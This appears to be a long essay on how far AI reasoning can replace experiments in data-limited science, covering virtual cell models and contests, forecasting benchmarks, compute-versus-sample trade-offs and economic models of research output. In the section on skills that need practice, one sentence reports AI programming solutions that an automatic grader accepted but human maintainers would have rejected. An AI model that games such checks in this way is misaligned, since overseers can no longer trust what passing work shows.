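*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) raises a similar problem with tests of language models that reason about cells. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a model can score well overall by naming those genes every time, even if it can't tell one disturbance from another. Identifying the disturbance from the response is a stricter test. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that three methods designed to predict responses performed close to chance on one such test with an unfamiliar cell line.

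Newer models have made some progress. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that outperformed four simple baselines at telling disturbances apart in three cell lines. But in embryonic stem cells, all five neural networks tested, including OCCAM, had at least ten times the average error of a baseline that just predicted the activity of undisturbed cells.

The strongest result so far is in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026). The team trained a language model on 564 million cells and then on experiments with 15,905 drugs, genes and other disturbances. They first subtracted the average response, so the model had to learn only what was specific to each case. Across 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the signal that could be recovered given the noise in the data. The average response recovered 33%, and the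 best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

### The virtual cell contests

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, runs an annual contest for such models. For the first contest, in 2025, it measured about 300,000 embryonic stem cells with 300 genes turned down. Competitors saw some of the results and predicted the rest. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline on average error. One of the three scores also rose when a model exaggerated its predictions, which some of the leading teams exploited.

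The 2026 contest was harder. Competitors received only data on undisturbed cells from six new cell lines, though they could use any other data they had, and had to predict the effects of turning down listed genes, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the experiment. The table gives the top three entries and, for comparison, one produced mainly by AI agents.

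| Entry | Final score | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | The company's own experiments on over 200 cell lines |
| FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Private and public experiments, over 37 million cells |
| VenusCell | 0.2199 | Public data |

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that all the leading teams looked up what had happened when someone turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the result for the new cell line. This was usually possible because earlier experiments on two common cell lines covered 298 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira, which had a large foundation model, combined the model's output with measured responses.

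The top models were worst at predicting what is particular to each cell line. When the same gene was turned down in different lines, the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. Noise may explain some of that gap, because it makes real responses look less alike than they are. But the models also predicted far too many changes. Turning down a gene typically had a clear effect on 22 to 44 others, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models do not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

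VenusCell is a good test of how far extra analysis can go. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents worked on a virtual cell model for 34 days with occasional human guidance. The agents tried 4,550 versions of the model, spent about $7,703, and raised its score on the practice cell lines from 0.10 to 0.23. The largest single gain came after a researcher noticed that one of the six measures had been stuck at zero. Another gain came from finding more public datasets. The final entry ranked 102nd of 807.

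FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 50% higher than the agents with public data, so the agents had not learned all they could from it. Illumina scored 0.105 higher still, which could be due to its private data or its methods. Nobody has run Illumina's method on public data alone to separate the two. A member of Illumina's team gave much of the credit to the depth, variety and quality of the data.

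### Millions of cells but few experiments

The datasets contain huge numbers of cells but far fewer treatments. The largest in Li and colleagues' comparison has 100 million cells but only 379 different treatments. Measuring more cells under the same treatment gives a more precise average for that treatment but reveals nothing directly about an untested one. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs. The dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used for pairs covers 124 pairs, in one kind of cell.

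Protein researchers had an advantage because each related sequence in their records is, in effect, the result of an experiment in which evolution changed several amino acids and the protein still worked. No comparable natural record shows what happens to a liver cell when one of its genes becomes less active.

The measurements are also noisy. If two repeats of an experiment have a correlation of ρ, with independent errors of the same size, a model that predicted the true response exactly would have a correlation of only √ρ with either repeat. If ρ is 0.25, the highest possible score is 0.5. For genes with weak effects, ρ can be low, and improving the model will not raise this limit.

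Even perfect RNA counts would leave a good deal undetermined, because different mechanisms can produce the same counts. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by a company that builds such models, calls RNA a "fingerprint" of the cell's hidden state. For example, suppose a cell makes p copies of a molecule per hour and destroys a fraction of them at rate d. The number of copies settles at

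x = p/d

A cell with p = 100 and d = 1 has 100 copies, and so does a cell with p = 10 and d = 0.1. Measurements of undisturbed cells would give only the ratio p/d, however many there were. If someone blocks production, however, the number of copies falls as 100e^(−dt). After an hour, the first cell has 37 copies left and the second has 90.

This may be why training on surveys of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers in the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. A simple linear model that used data from experiments on another cell line consistently did best.

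### Good fits with unknown parameters

In that example, some parameters are impossible to determine from undisturbed cells. More often in biology, the data could determine the parameters in principle but barely constrain them in practice. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two molecules that decay at rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per hour, and an instrument measures only their total. If both rates were 1.1 instead, the total would never differ from the original case by more than about 0.25% of its starting value. An instrument with an error of 1% would measure the average rate well but provide almost no information about the difference between the two.

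Physicists call models with many such loosely determined combinations "sloppy". They find these combinations by calculating λ, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters change in a given combination. The uncertainty in that combination is proportional to 1/√λ. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes in cells, such as the daily clock and responses to growth signals. All were sloppy, and the values of λ within each model typically differed by a factor of more than a million. Some combinations were therefore over a thousand times less certain than others, even with ideal data.

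A sloppy model can still predict a new experiment well if the result depends mainly on the parameter combinations that the old data determined. But if a new drug acts on a process whose rate the old data barely constrained, two versions of the model that fit those data equally well could predict opposite results.

Better experiments can reduce the problem. In 2010 Joshua Apgar and colleagues searched by computer for the most informative experiments for one of the sloppy models, which had 48 parameters. They calculated that five of these experiments, each changing the activity of several genes at once, could determine every parameter to within 10%. Critics replied that these experiments would require many very accurate measurements.

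The poor results with cells are partly due to models making poor use of the data they have. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested how well GEARS, a well-known neural network, predicted the effects of turning down genes that had not been turned down in its training data. Its predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.076 with the real ones. Using GEARS to pick out similar genes and averaging their measured responses raised this to 0.211. Using the true answer to choose the similar genes raised it to 0.592. The old experiments therefore contained good matches for many of the new genes, but GEARS failed to identify them. The 0.592 is somewhat too high, because genes chosen using the true answer can also match its noise.

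### Predicting results before the experiment

Virtual cells are meant to replace one kind of experiment, but researchers have also asked whether language models can predict experimental results more generally.

In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test based on summaries of neuroscience papers. Each question shows a real summary and a copy with the result changed, and the task is to pick the real one. Language models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. The researchers checked for memorization with a standard measure of how unusually predictable a text is to a model, and found no sign of it. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using the background and methods.

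In social science, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. They used GPT-4 to predict how different groups of people would answer after reading each message. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for studies that had not been published when the model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. However, GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

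Laboratory experiments look much harder to predict. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The experiments all came from papers published after March 2025, and the models had no web access. The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, while experts in the relevant specialties answered about 20% correctly.

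Part of the difference from BrainBench is the format. Only 40% of the SciPredict questions were multiple choice, and the rest asked for a number or a written answer. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%, so the best models did clearly better than chance. The memorization control is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI gives August 2025 as the end of GPT-5.2's training data. If that model had seen some of the papers, its true ability would be even lower than its score suggests. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

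The experts' one clear advantage was that they knew which results they could predict. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time when they judged that a question couldn't be answered without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they judged it very predictable. The models were correct about 20% of the time, regardless of the confidence they stated. In BrainBench, confident answers were more often correct, perhaps because the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each text instead of asking the model to rate itself. The models in SciPredict also did better on questions the experts considered predictable, so a laboratory could let its experts decide which of a model's forecasts to trust.

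### What a forecaster who is right 80% of the time is good for

An accuracy of 80% is very useful for deciding what to test first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 compounds have a desired effect, and a model classifies 80% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. It will select 8 of the good compounds and 198 of the other 990. Testing these 206 instead of all 1,000 saves almost four fifths of the work and still finds most of the good compounds. If the 10 compounds had a dangerous side effect instead, the two that the model missed could do serious harm.

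CellGemma's developers used their model in the first way. They wanted to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognize and kill them. They screened 15,000 compounds with the model, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of those it selected raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells. The effects varied between cell lines, so the researchers needed the tests to find out where the compounds worked.

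A forecast is less useful as a substitute for the result. If an experiment has two equally likely outcomes, its result provides 1 bit of information. After a forecast that is right 80% of the time, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the experiment would still provide most of that information. A scientist also cannot count the forecast as a new observation, because the model derived it from earlier data, some of which the scientist has probably already counted.

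The errors are also likely to affect the results that matter most, those that contradict existing theory. Suppose 80 of 100 experiments turn out as existing theory predicts. A model that always gives the textbook answer will be right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 results that could change the theory. A model trained on the physics of 1886 would probably have predicted that Michelson and Morley would see a shift of 0.4 of an interference fringe, far more than they observed.

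Laboratories could guard against this by running a random sample of the experiments whose results seem obvious. Suppose a model is confident about 200 experiments and wrong about 20 of them. Running 20 at random gives an almost 90% chance of catching at least one error, which is enough to show that the model's confidence is misplaced. On average, though, the sample would catch only 2 of the 20 errors, and the laboratory would have to run the other 180 experiments to find the rest.

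## What more reasoning is worth in a field short of data

Cell biology, cosmology and quantum gravity are data-limited fields, which means that a shortage of informative observations holds them back more than a shortage of ideas or calculation. How much a better reasoner could add to such a field depends on how far reasoning can replace observations. Statisticians can work this out quite precisely for some simple problems, where extra computing lets an analyst use fewer samples, down to a fixed minimum. For whole fields, economists have a formula but disagree about the most important number in it.

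### Trading computing for samples

Suppose researchers measure the activity of 20,000 genes in many people and want to identify 100 that vary together because of a hidden process. Statisticians call this problem sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the weighted combination of variables that varies most across samples. In sparse PCA, only a few of the weights are nonzero.

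In the standard model, each person's measurements are

x = √λ g v + noise

where v is the hidden pattern, g is a random number for how active the process is in that person, λ is the strength of the signal, and the noise has a variance of 1 for every gene. Of the p entries in v, only k differ from zero, and each of those has size 1/√k.

The k genes then have a variance of 1 + λ/k, compared with 1 for the rest. If λ = 1 and k = 100, the difference is 1%. An estimate of a variance from n samples has an error of about √(2/n), so a method that checks the genes one at a time needs on the order of k² samples to detect the difference. The right combination of 100 genes has a variance of 1 + λ = 2, which is much easier to detect. But there are about 10²⁷² ways to choose 100 genes from 20,000, and no computer could try them all.

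Ma and Wigderson (2015), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, give the number of samples needed as roughly

with unlimited computing: k log p

with known fast methods: k²

A "fast" method here is one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For 100 genes out of 20,000, the formulas give about 990 people with unlimited computing and 10,000 with a fast method, so unlimited computing would replace about 9,000 participants. It could not replace many more. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) cites a proof that no method, however slow, works reliably with far fewer than k log p samples, which is about 990 here.

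Both formulas leave out constant factors, which depend on the method and on λ, so the real saving could be several times larger or smaller. The saving also depends on k, the number of genes involved. With 10 genes instead of 100, the formulas give 99 and 100 people, so unlimited computing saves almost nothing. With more than about √p genes, ordinary PCA becomes the better fast method, because it needs about p/λ² samples regardless of the number of genes. The saving is therefore greatest when k is near √p, where it is about √p / log p, or 14-fold for 20,000 variables and 72-fold for a million.

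*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) presents methods between the two extremes. They examine every set of ℓ variables and need about k²/ℓ samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Genes examined together (ℓ) | People needed | Sets to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 3,300 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
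| 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 × 10³⁶ |

If a laboratory has enough computing to examine every pair of genes, a million times more would let it examine every set of three, but not every set of four. This would reduce the number of participants it needs from 5,000 to 3,300. Ding and colleagues also give evidence, though not a proof, that no other method does much better.

### Whether a better algorithm could close the gap

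A strong reasoner might find a cleverer algorithm, which would help far more than a faster computer. Nobody has proved that one can't exist. The main reason to doubt that one does is a related puzzle called planted clique. In a network of a million people, each pair knows each other with probability one half, except for a hidden group whose members all know one another. In principle, an analyst could find a hidden group of just over 40 people. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that known fast methods need a group of around 1,000, the square root of the population, and that decades of effort have not changed this.

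*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) improved the constant. The best earlier method that ran in nearly the least possible time could find groups of about 610 in a million. The new method finds groups of about 330, and would be about as quick if a common conjecture about multiplying matrices is true. The smallest group it can find still grows with the square root of the total. According to *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014), if planted clique is as hard as most experts believe, no fast method for sparse PCA can match the best slow one for some sample sizes.

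Arguments of this kind have sometimes been too pessimistic. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about four-dimensional tables of numbers where one standard way of estimating the limits of fast algorithms implied that they need at least p³ samples, but existing fast methods need only about p². AI has also started to overturn assumptions about what computers can do. In October 2026 OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, 2026). This conjecture says that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case, and many computer scientists had relied on it. The disproof does not provide a fast method for planted clique, but it does mean that wide belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence for it than before.

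If P = NP, a computer could quickly find the answer to any problem whose answer it can quickly check. A practical method for doing so would close the gap in sparse PCA. Most experts think P and NP differ, and the question was still open in early November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Later that month, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported only rumours. Even if P = NP, researchers would still need about k log p participants, because measurements from fewer would not contain enough information to determine the answer.

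### A production function for research

A whole field is more complicated than one statistical problem, but economists have a simple way to describe how two inputs combine. Let R be the amount of reasoning, E the number of experiments and Y the output of research, each equal to 1 today. If both inputs have equal weight,

Y = (½R^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If reasoning becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of reasoning to experiments by σ%. A high σ means one input can easily replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(RE).

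If reasoning increases a thousandfold while experiments stay the same, output rises as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in output | Increase with unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and experiments is below 1, a shortage of experiments limits the output that extra reasoning can produce, and most of the gain comes early. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in reasoning raises output 1.8-fold, and a further hundredfold increase adds little.

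The weights matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives reasoning a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. A thousandfold increase in reasoning would then multiply research effort by 126 instead of 32. But some of that labour is feeding mice and repairing equipment, so 0.7 is probably too high for reasoning alone, at least until robots can do such work.

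### Estimates of the elasticity

Most attempts to estimate σ for research concern AI research, where experiments consist of training and testing models on expensive chips. If thinking can closely substitute for computing for experiments, AI systems that improve AI could keep accelerating with existing chips. Otherwise, a shortage of chips would soon hold them back.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research. Epoch instead cited the figure for American manufacturing, about 0.7, which it thought low enough to prevent such an explosion. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, though, because a researcher short of chips can choose experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models, while a worker without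 a machine can't do much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of 2.58. But the models also grew, so an experiment on a model of the latest size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

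With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in reasoning would raise output about 330-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They say the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed a lot over time.

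Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that AI progress would accelerate without extra people or chips if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. That figure has been rising, and the paper does not rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

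None of these numbers applies directly to biology or physics. An experiment on an AI model runs on a computer in hours or weeks, while an experiment on ageing in mice takes years. Nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in reasoning in any field, and an elasticity estimated from smaller changes may not hold for such a large one.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrowed an idea from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. He listed five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed at which cells, animals and machines work; missing data; systems too chaotic to predict far ahead, such as three bodies orbiting one another; delays caused by laws, clinical trials and people's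 habits; and the laws of physics.

Amodei's example was particle physics, where accelerators provide too little data to choose between the many theories. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The muon's magnetism is a partial exception, since a better calculation removed an apparent conflict without a bigger machine.

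Amodei still expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argued that much of this progress comes from a few broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR, and that better researchers would invent such tools far more often. He also thought intelligence would gradually find ways around the other limits. At an elasticity of 0.5, with a fixed supply of experiments, the speed of progress could only double, so his tenfold speed-up depends largely on tools that make experiments cheaper or more informative.

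Some critics find the essay too cautious. They argue that AI systems may become far more capable than the best human scientists and could put more thought into one question than humanity has ever put into any subject, so it is hard to be sure that there is no way around a particular limit. Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple follows the same reasoning. The critics are right that human failure is weak evidence that something is impossible. But their argument does not help where the data provably lack the needed information, as when observational data fit three causal graphs equally well.

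Most real projects fall between these extremes. Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and three one-year rounds of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project takes three years instead of five. If AI can also design one round that replaces all three, the project takes one year. Large savings of this kind are sometimes possible, for example when researchers looking for causal links can randomize many variables at once. But researchers can't combine the rounds if they need the first result to know what to ask next.

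### Skills that need practice

A third group thinks that even fewer tasks can be done well by reasoning alone. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that people and machines become good at most things only by practising them, and that AI companies lack the data for this. Programmers have left records of their actual work online as code, but for tasks such as negotiating or raising money, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game.

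Reed argues that even if future AI learns far more from each example, this won't help if there are no examples. Reed also objects to the suggestion that AI could practise in simulations, because a simulation of a market would need to include the preferences of millions of people, which they reveal only by buying and selling. An isolated AI would also struggle to tell whether it was improving. In one well-known test of programming, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted.

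This argument is strongest for tasks that depend on other people's choices. It is weaker for natural science, where researchers sometimes know the laws well enough to simulate what they can't measure, as the groups calculating the muon's magnetism did with quarks. Cells fall in between because they obey known physics, but no computer can simulate a whole one atom by atom. The virtual cell contests showed how much models still depend on measured responses.

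Reed also concedes that AI could get its practice by working throughout the economy, so the claim is about speed and access. Reed expects organizations with records of real work to gain bargaining power over AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives this view some support. It finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have tended to come in fields with well-organized data, such as structural biology, rather than those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

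### Mathematics, where no experiment is needed

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can advance when data do not limit it. A proof needs no measurements, so E has no weight in the production function. A computer can also check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable language.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by its models at once, as 凤凰网 reports, and withdrew three the next day. One result from an OpenAI model rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, a possible kind of exception in number theory. Mathematicians had been trying to exclude them for decades, and everything needed for the proof had been available to them throughout. The original proof was eight pages long. Mathematicians soon shortened it, and Ben Green of Oxford got it down to five.

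AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the check was complete in under 48 hours. By comparison, the BABAR collaboration published its analysis of the full set of pion data 18 years after the detector stopped running.

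Theoretical physics resembles mathematics up to a point. AI agents now solve nearly all the research calculations that experts set them, but a correct calculation in string theory does not show that the theory describes our universe. If reasoning keeps getting cheaper, experiments will account for a growing share of the cost and delay in every field that needs them.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

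Scientists already report something like this. In 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech research group published a study based on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, 2,690 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study.

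The researchers said that AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Of those who saved time, 88% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's work, and nearly half spent more than a quarter.

This would be expected if the tasks in research are complements, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes for AI research, because speeding up one task then makes the others more of a constraint. But only about a quarter of the researchers surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The figures are also the respondents' own estimates, and two of the three organizations behind the study belong to a company that sells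 AI.

The study did not assess whether the hypotheses in the backlog are good, though Codreanu thinks many are worth considering. If AI mainly produces plausible ideas that turn out to be wrong, it will lengthen the queue without helping laboratories discover more. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which suggests some of the extra ideas are fairly obvious. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

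AI could help decide which hypotheses to test first, just as a fairly accurate model can pick out the compounds most worth testing. A laboratory would then find more true hypotheses with the same number of experiments, but it would still have to run them to know which hypotheses were true.

### Raising the supply of experiments

The calculation for a thousandfold increase in reasoning kept the number of experiments fixed, but AI can also help researchers do more of them. It can design instruments, control robots and write the software that analyzes the results. The next table shows what happens if the number of experiments also rises tenfold.

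| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output, experiments fixed | Output, ten times the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 37-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 303-fold |

Running ten times as many experiments multiplies output by almost ten if reasoning is a poor substitute for experiments, but adds only 14% if it is a good one. The people who most doubt what reasoning alone can do therefore have the most reason to want AI used in the laboratory.

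Automated laboratories already exist. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that worked among ordinary laboratory equipment and ran 688 experiments in eight days. An algorithm chose each batch based on the earlier results, and the robot found a mixture six times better than the first ones at producing hydrogen from water using light. Early in 2026 OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%.

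More experiments do not guarantee more knowledge, because someone has to interpret the results. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases, the automated analysis had apparently mistaken a known compound with a disordered arrangement of atoms for a new, ordered one. Better reasoning about the measurements would have prevented the mistake.

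Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, makes the optimistic case that companies can now add AI researchers by building data centers. The number of researchers used to depend on how many talented people a country could train, which took decades for each person. Each AI researcher can also read a field's whole literature very quickly, and even if they don't solve any single problem much faster, they can work on many at once. Smith points to Anthropic's first results from six drug development partnerships, which include about 35,000 antibody designs. Almost all of that work has yet to be tested in people.

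Extra laboratories help most at that stage, because researchers can run thousands of quick tests side by side. Later stages are harder to speed up. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, however many dishes there are, and measuring five-year survival takes five years. Researchers can sometimes measure a quicker sign instead, such as a change in the blood, but they have to show that it predicts survival, which requires data from patients who have already been followed for years.
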